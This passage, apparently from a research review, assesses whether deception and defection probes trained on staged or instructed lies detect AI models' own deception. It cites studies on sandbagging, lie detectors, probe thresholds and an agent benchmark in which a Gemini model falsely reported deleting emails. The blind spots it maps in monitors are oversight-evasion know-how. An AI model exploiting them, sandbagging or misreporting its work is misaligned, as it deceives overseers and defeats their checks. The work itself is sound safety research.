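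The theorem about perfect labels shows only that this may happen, and it assumes that training has no preference among solutions that fit the labels. Fitting a probe doesn't meet that assumption, because the penalty on the length of w selects one direction from the many that separate the training texts. Friedl and colleagues also restrict their result to feedback on behaviour and leave feedback based on interpretability to future work. Still, correct labels alone can't guarantee that a probe finds the right direction. If a probe does detect the act, it does so because of the fitting method, the choice of examples or the way the model arranges its activations.

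### Whether a tenth of the direction is enough

The fitting method may well make this problem worse. If staged attempts differ from ordinary outputs mainly in how they read, a difference of means will mainly measure that. Roger hoped that a direction that was only 10% "a takeover attempt" would still be enough, and we can calculate when it would be.

Suppose a probe scores a text as 0.9s + 0.1d, where s measures how much the text reads like human-written misbehaviour and d measures the act itself. In deployment the model writes everything, so suppose also that s has the same average for real attempts and harmless outputs, and d is 10 higher for real attempts. Real attempts then score 1 point higher on average. Variation in style makes that gap harder to detect, because if s has a standard deviation of σ within each group, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.9σ.

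If the scores are normally distributed with the same variance in both groups and there is no other noise, the AUROC is Φ(1/(0.9σ√2)) and the recall at a 1% false-positive rate is Φ(1/(0.9σ) − 2.33). Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

| Standard deviation of s in deployment | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | above 0.999 | above 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 46% |
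| 1 | 0.78 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 4% |

So the reply works if the model's style hardly varies in deployment, but not if it varies a lot. Recall also falls much sooner than AUROC as the variation increases.

How small these deviations are depends on the scale of s. If the direction is a difference of means, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 imply that the training texts differed nine times as much in s as in d. If the gap in d was 10, the gap in s was 90, and a standard deviation of 2 is about 2% of the stylistic difference between the staged texts and the ordinary ones. A model's style could easily vary by that much between debugging code for one user and writing a heist story for another. Logistic regression with weaker regularisation might do better, but only if style varies within each class of the training set.

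The calculation also favours the probe by assuming that style is unrelated to defection. If a defecting model writes blandly, so that s is 1 lower in its real attempts than in ordinary outputs, the gap in scores shrinks from 1 point to 0.1. The AUROC then falls to 0.65, even with the smallest standard deviation in the table.

### Pirates, poets and the Gemma models

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) measured how style affects probes on four of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. Kumar trained a logistic regression on the activations at the last token of each answer. On new questions of the same kind, its AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model.

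Kumar then also told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, a five-year-old or a robot, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each style. Without retraining, the probe's average AUROC across the styles was 0.652 for the smallest model, 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.609 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest. On the largest model, no style gave more than 0.544, so adding a style instruction reduced a nearly perfect probe to about chance. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite the features the probe relies on.

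In a further experiment, Kumar added answers in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) to the training set and tested the new probe on the other four. On the largest model its average AUROC was 0.983. Kumar concludes that the failure came entirely from narrow training data. But the second experiment also read the activations at a different layer, and at that layer the plain probe already did well:

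| Style absent from training (27-billion model) | Plain probe, layer 27 | Plain probe, layer 34 | Probe trained on four other styles, layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Average | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Most of the improvement, from 0.485 to 0.921, came with the change of layer, and the varied training texts added the last 0.062. Something else may have changed as well. Kumar mentions a change of layer only for the largest model, but the plain probe's figures for the 4-billion-parameter model also differ between the two experiments, with its AUROC on robotic answers rising from 0.542 to 0.993.

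The varied texts may still have helped in choosing the layer. On plain answers, every layer beyond the first 30% of the network had an AUROC above 0.996. A developer with only plain answers would therefore have faced the identification problem for layers as well as directions, with almost no grounds for preferring layer 34 to layer 27.

Another of Kumar's results counts more heavily against the probe. Models often failed to lie when told to, and 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" answers, depending on the model, still contained the correct answer. If the probe detected false statements, it should have scored these lower. On the largest model, its AUROC was 1.000 for successful lies and 0.998 for failed ones. The check for success was crude. It only looked for the reference answer as a string, so it counted "World War II" as a lie because the reference said "WWII". But both AUROCs are so close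 to perfect that sorting the answers better would hardly change them. The probe was detecting that the model had been told to deceive.

That could still be useful, because a model that tries to lie and fails is worth catching. Kumar points out that an intention to deceive would produce the same pattern, but thinks the probe is more likely detecting the instruction itself. In a transformer, the activations at the last token can carry information from the whole prompt, including the instruction to lie. A classifier given only the words of the largest model's plain answers did no better than guessing, so the probe had access to more than vocabulary. The tests with new styles can't show which explanation is right, because the prompts included the instruction to answer falsely in every style. A model that defects for its own reasons would have no such instruction in its prompt.

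### The right direction was there, but the training data didn't favour it

If a probe fails on new material, the model may have no general marker of deception, or it may have one that the probe missed. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, distinguish these possibilities in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

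The probe's AUROC was 0.706 on reports about insider trading, 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then trained probes directly on each test dataset, using only the first 100 principal components of the role-playing activations. These probes reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the activations contained enough information for a more accurate probe.

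Next they used a search program to choose a few of the components. At each step it added the one that most improved performance on labelled examples from the test dataset, but it still fitted the probe's weights only to the role-playing data. With about 14 components, the AUROC on sandbagging rose from 0.606 to 0.832, and with about 15, the AUROC on insider-trading reports rose from 0.706 to 0.929. A probe trained only on staged role-play could therefore detect deception in quite different material, provided that labelled examples of that material were used to choose its components. Selecting the components that the original probe weighted most heavily gave no better transfer than using all the components. Judging by the examples that activated them most, these heavily weighted components appeared to encode surface features of the role-playing texts.

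This supports the optimists' view that the model has something general for a probe to find, at least for these kinds of deception, and that staged texts activate it, but also the sceptics' view that ordinary fitting doesn't find it reliably. The search program needed labelled cases from the test dataset, which a developer who hasn't yet seen a defection won't have.

Yoo and Skapars therefore tried a method that needs no such cases. They gave a language model the role-playing texts that activated each component most and least, and asked it to describe the difference and rate how well the component would generalise. They kept the 19 components that twice received the highest rating given, 6 out of 10. This raised the AUROC to 0.881 on insider-trading reports but only to 0.662 on sandbagging, the dataset least like the training data. The method also brings human ideas back into the probe, because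 the model gives higher ratings to components whose descriptions sound like deception in general. A component that marked an unfamiliar kind of misconduct, with no obvious description, would probably get a low rating.

All of this comes from one small model and one training dataset. The researchers also didn't delete the selected components to check whether the model uses them when it deceives.

### When the two classes have different authors

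Style is hard to define, but one way to test its influence is to control who wrote the text. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues) tested whether detectors trained on honest and deceptive text could catch sandbagging. When the test mixed outputs from different models, the detector caught 89% of the sandbagging. When the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model, it caught 2%. The detector had learned to recognise which model was writing, and could even separate two sets of honest answers if different models had written them.

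Their detector read embeddings, which are numerical summaries of finished text, not the activations of the model that wrote it. The result therefore suggests a way defection probes might fail, but can't show that they do. The same mistake in the training data would be easy to make with activations, though. In the theft experiment, the theft advice and the harmless texts came from different sources, so recognising the prose of the model that wrote the advice would have helped the probe tell them apart.

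Lin and colleagues recommend testing every detector on pairs of honest texts from different sources. A developer of defection probes could ask the people who stage takeover attempts to also write harmless tasks. If the probe scores these human-written tasks much higher than the model's own harmless outputs, it has learned to respond partly to who wrote the text. Lin and colleagues also report a method that compares a model's answers across contexts and catches 67% of sandbagging at a 5% false-positive rate, so sandbagging did leave traces that a detector could use.

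### Synthetic examples that worked

The best evidence against the objection comes from probes that detect high-stakes conversations. McKenzie and colleagues trained these probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations, using only texts written by GPT-4o. They tested the probes on six outside datasets, including clinical notes, mental health posts and prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The average AUROC was above 0.91. A probe that had learned only how GPT-4o writes about danger should have done much worse on clinical notes.

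Adding as few as 32 real conversations to the training set improved the probe significantly, which suggests that the synthetic texts lacked something useful. But even with 256 real conversations, the probe was better with the synthetic texts than without them, so some of what it learned from them carried over to real data.

Two features of this experiment made the identification problem milder than it would be for a takeover probe. First, GPT-4o wrote both the high-stakes and the low-stakes texts by the same procedure, so its style couldn't distinguish the classes. Second, the stakes are visible in the text, so an invented message about a patient with chest pain is a real example of a high-stakes text. A takeover probe's training data would lack this second feature, because writing about a model's betrayal doesn't make a model betray anyone.

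Even so, the probe learned some verbal cues. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed "emergency". It could fail on requests with ethical-sounding language, such as ones advocating "responsible money laundering". Phrases like "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score in dangerous situations, despite the filtering for such words, and jokes could lower it too.

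GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes", as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. But human annotators agreed substantially with the labels, which reduces this concern for cases people can judge.

### What varied examples can remove

We can work out fairly exactly how variety in the training texts affects a difference-of-means probe. Suppose that a trait, such as pirate talk, adds a fixed vector t to an activation, and that a share p of the positive texts and a share q of the negative texts have it. The trait then contributes (p − q)t to the probe's direction. If half of the texts in each class contain pirate talk, the contribution is zero. If all of the positive texts and none of the negative texts do, it is t. A million staged attempts would give about the same p and q as a hundred if the same kind of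 people wrote them.

Developers can balance any trait they can name and vary, including tone, length, language and author. *Coup probes* suggests using AI assistance to make the staged attempts look less obviously human and measuring whether that helps. It also suggests training a smaller model on the dataset to find cues that reveal the answer. Kumar's results offer some hope for traits that nobody thought to vary. Training on four styles also helped with sarcasm, though sarcasm remained the hardest of the styles left out of training.

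An instruction to deceive is harder to balance, because in every style Kumar tried, all the deceptive examples had one and none of the honest examples did (p = 1, q = 0). Researchers would need lies the model told without being asked, or honest answers it gave despite an instruction to lie. Replacing human-written examples with a model's own lies isn't enough either. When Anthropic fine-tuned open models to recognise lies those models had told, the AUROC reached 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on others.

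When people, or models acting for them, label texts by reading them, researchers cannot balance the trait of being recognised as misbehaviour. Every positive text has this trait and no negative text does, so p is 1 and q is 0 by definition, and bringing them closer together would mean mislabelling the data. A probe trained on these texts could therefore be a human simulator, however many styles and authors the training set contains. If researchers plant the misbehaviour themselves, they can label code as having a backdoor even if no reviewer would notice it. Such examples could teach a probe to flag acts that look harmless to people, though the training set would still include only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone had thought of planting.

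## The case that defection is several things, each needing its own probe

Flattering a user, hiding an ability and inventing a source may have little in common inside a model. If so, no single direction in its activations picks out all three, however good the examples are, and developers have to decide which kind of misconduct worries them and build a probe for it. The optimists and the sceptics both assume that defection is one thing, and disagree about whether a probe finds it.

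Natarajan and colleagues argue that deception is several things, each needing its own probe. Deception is narrower than defection, since a model can sabotage a program without telling anyone anything false. The researchers also didn't test agents that use tools.

### How much depends on the instruction

They trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, using the paired honest and deceptive instructions described earlier. They varied the wording of the instructions, the set of facts that followed them, and the layer and tokens the probe read. They ran an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among these factors. The wording accounted for 70.6% of the variation, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the wording accounted for 71.0%.

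These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They tried only three layers on Gemma, although changing the layer made a very large difference to Kumar's probe. A large share for wording also doesn't show that deception comes in several kinds. If one instruction gave the best probe for every kind of deception, wording would still explain most of the variance, and a developer could use that instruction for all of them. The heterogeneity argument holds only if different instructions give the best probes for different kinds of deception.

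Natarajan and colleagues took 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery, from a taxonomy in the National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a book about human performance with a chapter on deception. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a pair of instructions for each type. The pair for evasion is an instruction to answer directly and an instruction to deflect or change the subject without outright lying. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own honest and deceptive answers. Several of the datasets came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict the answers they give when asked neutrally.

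| Dataset | AUROC, generic instruction | AUROC, best of the 16 types |
|---|---|---|
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing a user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

Using the best probe for each dataset raised the average by 0.108, while using the best single probe for all ten datasets raised it by 0.032. About 30% of the larger gain comes from the first dataset in the table, where the generic probe did worse than guessing. In one example, the model, playing a Boeing spokesperson, truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX. The generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions to tell overt lies didn't. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe may respond to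 truthful answers when the role calls for a lie.

The comparison is a little unfair to the single probe. The researchers chose it using 150 examples from three of the ten datasets, none of them from MASK, so a broader sample might have led them to a better probe.

### Why the larger gain is an upper bound

The researchers got the figure of 0.108 by running all the type probes on each dataset and keeping the highest score. Someone choosing among the same probes in advance could at best match that, and would do worse whenever they guessed wrong.

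The highest of several scores is also partly luck. Suppose 16 probes each have a true AUROC of 0.70 and are tested on 100 honest and 100 deceptive answers. Each measured AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.037. If the errors were independent, the best of the 16 would typically score about 0.765, which is 0.065 above its true value. Real probes' errors are correlated because the probes score the same answers, so the true bias is probably smaller. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, studied the same problem in medical statistics with 124 classifier variants, and warn that reporting only the best result can make a method look substantially better than it is.

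Natarajan and colleagues tested whether the best probe for each dataset had won by luck. They split each dataset in half, chose the best of the 16 type probes on one half, and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The differences between probes are therefore at least partly real, but finding them this way requires labelled examples of the deception the developer wants to catch.

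They also tested whether a developer could choose a probe by the name of its deception type alone. For each type, they generated new scenarios that told the model either to deceive in that way or not to, using different wording from the training instructions. The probe built for a type beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases. It ranked among the top three in 8 of 16, where a random order would put it there in about three. Knowing the type therefore helps, but in half the cases at least three other probes did better than the matching one. The test was also easy, because the prompts asked for the same behaviour as the training instructions. As with Kumar's probes, a high score could mean that the probe detects the instruction to deceive.

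The 16 types of deception also overlapped. When the researchers compared the probes' scores across all the test answers, the types fell into three groups, with counterfeiting (making up sources) on its own. White lies and forgery were in the same group, where scores were strongly correlated. According to the National Research Council's chapter, society tolerates white lies, and people consider some deceptions more harmful than others. The probes evidently didn't separate deceptions by social tolerance or perceived harm. Natarajan and colleagues concede that part of what their probes detect may be a general intention to deceive.

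### Detectors that learned one kind of lie at a time

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), including Roger, who wrote *Coup probes*, searched unsuccessfully for a general lie detector. They devised 12 settings that lead open models to lie. In one, a model must play chess badly to avoid being deleted. In another, a star marks a wrong answer, and the model picks that answer but gives a different reason. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. GPT-5, acting as judge, changed about a quarter of the original labels.

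They then trained Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" about a transcript, using half of the lie types for training and the other half for testing. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model without this training.

Transfer, where it occurred, followed surface similarity. A detector trained on models denying that they could do an ASCII task also worked on models pretending to be bad at chess, and in both cases the model claims to be incapable. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play, and almost no other training data helped with sandbagging. Mixing in more datasets didn't improve detection of new types of lie. The detectors learned mostly from the first 400 examples, and the gains were limited to the kinds of lie in their training data.

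These detectors were fine-tuned models, not probes. Fine-tuning changes how the model computes its answer, so the detectors could learn the surface features of each setting much more freely than a probe could. Their failure therefore doesn't show that the original activations lack a direction common to all lies. It is some evidence that such a direction wasn't the easiest thing to learn, because training would otherwise probably have found it. Hopkins and colleagues limit their negative result to supervised fine-tuning and say that methods using internal representations may do better.

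One of their own results may count against the heterogeneity view. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompting and no fine-tuning. If a large enough model can detect so many kinds of lie with one question, the narrowness of the Gemma detectors may be due more to Gemma, or to fine-tuning, than to the nature of lying.

### The same question with probes

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of the three, then tested the probes on lies that the open model Mistral Small 3.1 had told in four other settings. No type of training lie worked best in all four settings, and the mixture never worked best. They conclude that a single detector is "fundamentally limited" and propose a set of specialised probes, with a mechanism to send each activation to the right one. But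 their training sets had only 1,000 examples, and they didn't thoroughly test whether the differences were statistically significant.

Moustafa and colleagues got their oddest result on a dataset in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. The probes' AUROC there was mostly between 0.12 and 0.19, so they usually ranked the lies as more honest than the honest answers. The researchers infer that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way to a fabrication.

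*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) suggests a simpler explanation. In the version of this dataset for Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, and checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that gives "I do not know the answer" a low score would therefore tend to score lies lower than honest replies, whatever the model represents about lying. Among replies that used exactly that sentence, the paper's three main directions for deceptive character did no better than random directions on Llama and Qwen.

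They then built a probe for this one kind of lie. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and inserted the same denial after every question. Because the reply never varies, the difference of means reflects whether the model knows the answer. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. A matched probe can therefore work, at least on some models, where general directions could only respond to the wording.

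### A list drawn up by people

Someone has to notice a kind of lie before they can build a probe for it. Mahadik and Skapars published a persona direction that contrasts deceptive with honest characters, but none of their eight deceptive characters lied by denying what it knew. When Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the direction for Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC on these false denials was 0.148, where chance is 0.5. Because the characters didn't include this kind of lie, the detector usually rated false denials as less deceptive than honest answers.

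Matched probes thus require a human-written list of misbehaviours, which reading activations was supposed to make unnecessary. A developer who has named the kinds of misconduct could also give those names to a text monitor as instructions. The probe still has an advantage only for the listed kinds, where it may catch concealment that no reader would recognise. Hopkins and colleagues similarly note that their own categories, which they built around human intuitions, may not match anything the model represents.

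A longer list doesn't fully solve this, because every added probe brings its own false alarms. If 16 independent probes each flagged 1% of harmless texts, together they would flag about 15%. To keep the total at 1%, each could flag only about 0.06%, and the stricter thresholds would lower recall. Probes that overlap, as these did, would add fewer false alarms but also detect less that the others miss. Sending each text to one specialised probe would avoid the problem, but the system choosing the probe would first have to recognise the kind of misconduct, and people would have to train that system on their own categories.

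### Whether one direction can cover several kinds

Natarajan and colleagues' own findings suggest that one probe may detect several kinds of deception. Changing the facts hardly affected their probes, and they infer that the probes detect the intention to deceive, whatever the lie is about. But their training data pairs every fact with both an honest and a deceptive instruction, so the content of the facts largely cancels out of the probe's direction whether or not that inference is right. The better evidence is that the generic probe, trained only on short factual statements, reached 0.984 when the model was trying to convince a user of something false.

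Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that poor transfer between probes does not rule out a general direction. Suppose activations have two entries, with honest answers at (0,0), flattering lies at (1,2) and invented facts at (1,−2). A difference-of-means probe trained on flattering lies has the direction (1,2), so it gives invented facts a score of 1×1 + 2×(−2) = −3, which is below the honest score of 0. A probe trained on invented facts fails on flattering lies in the same way. A probe trained on equal numbers of both has the direction (1,0) and catches both.

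They found this pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one of five kinds of true and false statement worked on the other four, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one. This doesn't conflict with the result from Hopkins and colleagues, because they tested on kinds of lie they had left out of training. In the toy example, a new kind of lie at (0,2) would score 0 on the combined probe, the same as an honest answer. Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss new types of deception.

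A probe can detect several kinds of lie without having found anything they share. If flattery were at (2,0) and invented facts at (0,2), they would have nothing in common, but a probe along the direction (1,1) would score both at 2. Such a direction is easy to find when activations have thousands of entries and there are only a handful of kinds. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility after finding that steering a smaller Llama model along the general direction made it slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while steering along most of the specific directions made it better. This matters to a developer mainly when a new kind of lie appears, because there is no reason to expect a probe that only combines features of known kinds to catch it.

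Testing on kinds left out of training is therefore more informative, and the results are mixed. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on all but one of their Llama datasets at a time and tested it on the one left out. Its average AUROC was 0.915, excluding false denials of knowledge. So varied examples helped with unfamiliar lies, except for those denials, which the other detectors had also failed on. *Rift* (2026) reports an average of 0.821 when a probe was trained on role-played lies and tested on bluffs in a game, or the reverse, across different model families. In both cases, though, researchers had asked for the lies.

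There is also some evidence that the general distinction is more stable than the types. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 70B's answers when it was instructed to deceive, then tested them on lies it told without such instructions. The probe for deception in general had an AUROC of 0.918, but a probe for distinguishing fabrication, omission and honesty correctly labelled only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions. If the model really represented deception by type, one would expect the second probe to have done better. However, the study tested only one model, and the two probes were trained on different tokens.

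Hollinsworth and colleagues cite Natarajan and colleagues' finding as a reason to use richer data and larger probes, but Natarajan and colleagues advise nearly the opposite. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes were still improving on SHADE-Arena at 153,000 training examples. However, every smaller training set also drew on all 28 groups of examples, so the trend shows that more examples help but doesn't show whether more kinds of examples would.

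## Whether staged examples carry over to conduct the model chose

In most experiments so far, researchers asked the model for the deception that their probes then detected. The optimistic and sceptical views make clearly different predictions only when the model deceives without being asked. On the optimistic view, staged texts activate the model's own marker of deception, so a probe trained on them should detect unrequested deception almost as well. On the sceptical view, the probe responds to the instruction to deceive or to how staged lies read, so it should do much worse.

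A study can report good generalisation after going only a short way from its training data. Suppose a developer trains a probe by telling a model to lie about simple facts. The test can then move away from that in four steps:

1. New wording: the model again lies about facts on request, but in the style of a pirate.
2. New task: the prompt asks for a different kind of deception, such as deliberately failing a test.
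3. Pressure without an instruction: the model has some reason to deceive, such as a mistake to hide, but nobody tells it to.
4. Training: the prompt supplies neither an instruction nor a reason, because the model's training has made it deceive.

The prompt contains fewer clues at each step, but a later step isn't always harder for a probe. Kumar's probe fell to chance at the first step on the largest Gemma model, while the probe MacDiarmid and colleagues built from a yes/no pair worked almost perfectly on sleeper agents, which belong to the fourth step.

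### From factual statements to insider trading

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the best-known attempt to go beyond the second step. They trained their probe on activations from Llama 3.3 70B, using the paired instructions described earlier.

They then tested the probe in three kinds of scenario. In one, the model plays a stock trader who has acted on an illegal tip and must explain the trade to a manager. In another, it sandbags, and in the last, it plays a character with a motive to lie. Only the insider trading scenario clearly reaches the third step, because nobody tells the model to mislead the manager. The other two are closer to a new task, because the prompt gives the model its aim or role.

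The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on these tests. This is some of the best evidence that staged examples carry over to conduct the model chose, because the half-finished training sentences about things like blue whales have little in common with a trader's report to a manager. Yoo and Skapars got much lower figures on similar tests, but with a smaller model and a different training set. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called probes promising but judged current performance insufficient as a robust defence against deception.

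### A threshold that was too low

They also reported catching 95 to 99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?*, they could reproduce the published recall only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the method described in the original paper and the code released with it.

The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold for a 1% false positive rate should be the score that 1% of harmless replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the replies and set the threshold at the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, recall on the role-playing data fell from 96% to 73.2%.

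Short replies can cause this. Suppose 98 harmless replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 3. Only 10 of the 19,610 tokens score 3, so the pooled calculation puts the threshold at about 0. But two of the 100 replies average 3, so the real false-positive rate is 2%, twice what the developer intended. If the developer raises the threshold to bring the rate down to 1%, the probe will miss some deceptive replies.

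The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, which uses no threshold, so the evidence that the direction carries over to new scenarios still stands. But the probe would be less useful as an alarm, because on role-play it would miss about a quarter of the deceptive replies instead of one in 25. According to Cooney and colleagues, the original paper had already warned that thresholds were unstable and that a small change, such as using a different layer, could alter recall a great deal.

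*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* found the same weakness by holding recall fixed and letting false positives vary. The researchers trained detectors on either MASK or 612 simple true and false statements, then applied them to a large set of chat responses. This change of task could raise the false-positive rate to impractical levels. The researchers conclude that a detector's training data must cover the kind of text it will monitor.

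### Instructed and spontaneous lies in the same model

The insider-trading tests only measure transfer from staged to unstaged deception. In September 2026, Luikham published a comparison of transfer in both directions on Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt contained a scenario, a true fact and a question about that fact. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous set, the scenario gave the model an incentive to deceive, but the prompt didn't tell it whether to do so. GPT-4.1 Mini then judged which of these answers were deceptive.

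A probe trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception. A probe trained on spontaneous examples reached 0.981 on new ones, so training on staged examples lowered the AUROC by about 0.06. The true drop may be a little larger, because 0.918 comes from the best combination of training and test tokens that Luikham found. There was almost no loss in the other direction, where a probe trained on spontaneous deception reached 0.999 on instructed deception.

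Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also works elsewhere. The judge's imperfect labels may also have kept the probe from relying on features specific to one setting. But the asymmetry may only mean that instructed deception is easier to detect. The deception directions for the two settings had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrications and 0.435 for omissions, compared with about 0.011 for unrelated directions. They therefore overlap by about half, whichever direction one starts from.

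Suppose that activations vary equally in every direction, and that the average deceptive and honest answers are nine standard deviations apart for instructed deception and three for spontaneous deception. If the directions fitted to the two settings have a cosine similarity of 0.5, each keeps half of the gap in the other setting. The direction fitted to spontaneous deception then separates instructed answers by 4.5 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.999, while the direction fitted to instructed deception separates spontaneous answers by 1.5, for an AUROC of 0.86. The scores differ even though neither direction is better than the other. The real probes used logistic regression and different tokens, so this example doesn't model them closely, but it shows that the asymmetry alone is weak evidence for collecting one kind of example over the other.

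Luikham also tested whether the directions influence what the model does. Subtracting the instructed fabrication direction turned about 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 35% for random directions. There were few fabrications to test, but the gap is large. Still, this is weaker evidence for a shared marker than it looks, because these directions came from the last token of the prompt, where the instructed and spontaneous directions were nearly orthogonal (cosines of 0.052 and 0.008). So a direction from staged prompts can suppress unstaged lying, but it isn't the direction that the successful probes use.

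The last prompt token also matters for early warning. A probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception at that token had an AUROC of only 0.604, whereas Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe read the same position and separated the prompts almost perfectly. Perhaps a trigger determines what the model will do before it starts writing, while a reason to lie does so only during the response. If so, a probe could detect the second kind of lie only after it had begun. The spontaneous-deception results come from one model, in scenarios that GPT-5 mini wrote.

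### Agents that misreport their own work

*AgentDecept*, published in October 2026, tests the third step on longer, more ordinary tasks. Agents work in simulated email, shopping and payment applications, and each of the 477 task variants adds some pressure, such as a broken file or a notice from someone in authority. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query limit while clearing out a mailbox. It deleted nothing but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. A judge model compared such reports with the record of what each agent had seen and done.

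The falsification probe's AUROC of 0.979 came from only 37 runs with a falsified report and 295 without. The probe caught 7 of the 37 falsified runs (18.9%) at a 1% false-positive rate, 21 (56.8%) at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. A developer who moved the threshold slightly would therefore catch a very different share of the falsified runs.

The false-positive rates also understate how often harmless runs are flagged, because they are per turn, while recall is per run. A run lasts about 16 turns on average. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of harmless runs, and a 2% rate about 28%. Alarms probably cluster within runs, which would lower those figures, but a person reviewing whole runs would still see false alarms in far more than 1% of the harmless ones.

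The labels for falsification came from real runs in which agents had misreported their work, so staged training examples do not explain the low recall. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote invented dialogues for training, but mainly to add examples of concealment and evasive wording, which were scarce.

The deceiving agents in this experiment were Gemini models, whose activations the researchers couldn't read, so they replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on its activations. GLM hadn't deceived anyone and was only reading transcripts in which the tool output contradicted the final report. The experiment therefore shows that one model's activations reflect another model's visible misreporting, which is useful for monitoring, but it can't show whether a model's activations reveal its own misreporting.

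### Deception that comes from training

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues built *Liars' Bench* (2025) to test how far lie detectors generalise. It collects lies from open models, some of which were prompted to lie and some of which lie because of how the researchers fine-tuned them. According to Cooney and colleagues' summary of the results, probes of the Goldowsky-Dill type performed close to chance in many of its settings.

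Moustafa and colleagues ran their own probes on part of this benchmark, and three of their datasets each fall on a different step. In the first, the prompt tells the model to convince a user of something false about itself, for instance that it is human. In the second, the model faces multiple-choice questions in a harmful context and picks answers that contradict beliefs it has shown elsewhere. In the third, fine-tuning has taught the model the user's gender and trained it to deny knowing. The table gives AUROCs for a logistic regression at two depths in the model, trained on other labelled examples, and for a probe trained on half of the same dataset.

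| Lie | Step | Trained elsewhere, 20% depth | Trained elsewhere, 66% depth | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user, on instruction | 2 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers in a harmful context | 3 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 4 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The probe carried over reasonably well to instructed lies and poorly to the other lies. A developer who had only instructed lies to test on would make this worse by choosing the deeper layer, where the probe scored most of the lies in a harmful context lower than honest answers.

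The last column probably doesn't show that the signal was already there and the training examples missed it, because a probe trained on the same dataset can use anything that separates the two groups, including the wording of a denial. That probe also used activations from the answer to a follow-up question, while the logistic regression used activations from the original reply.

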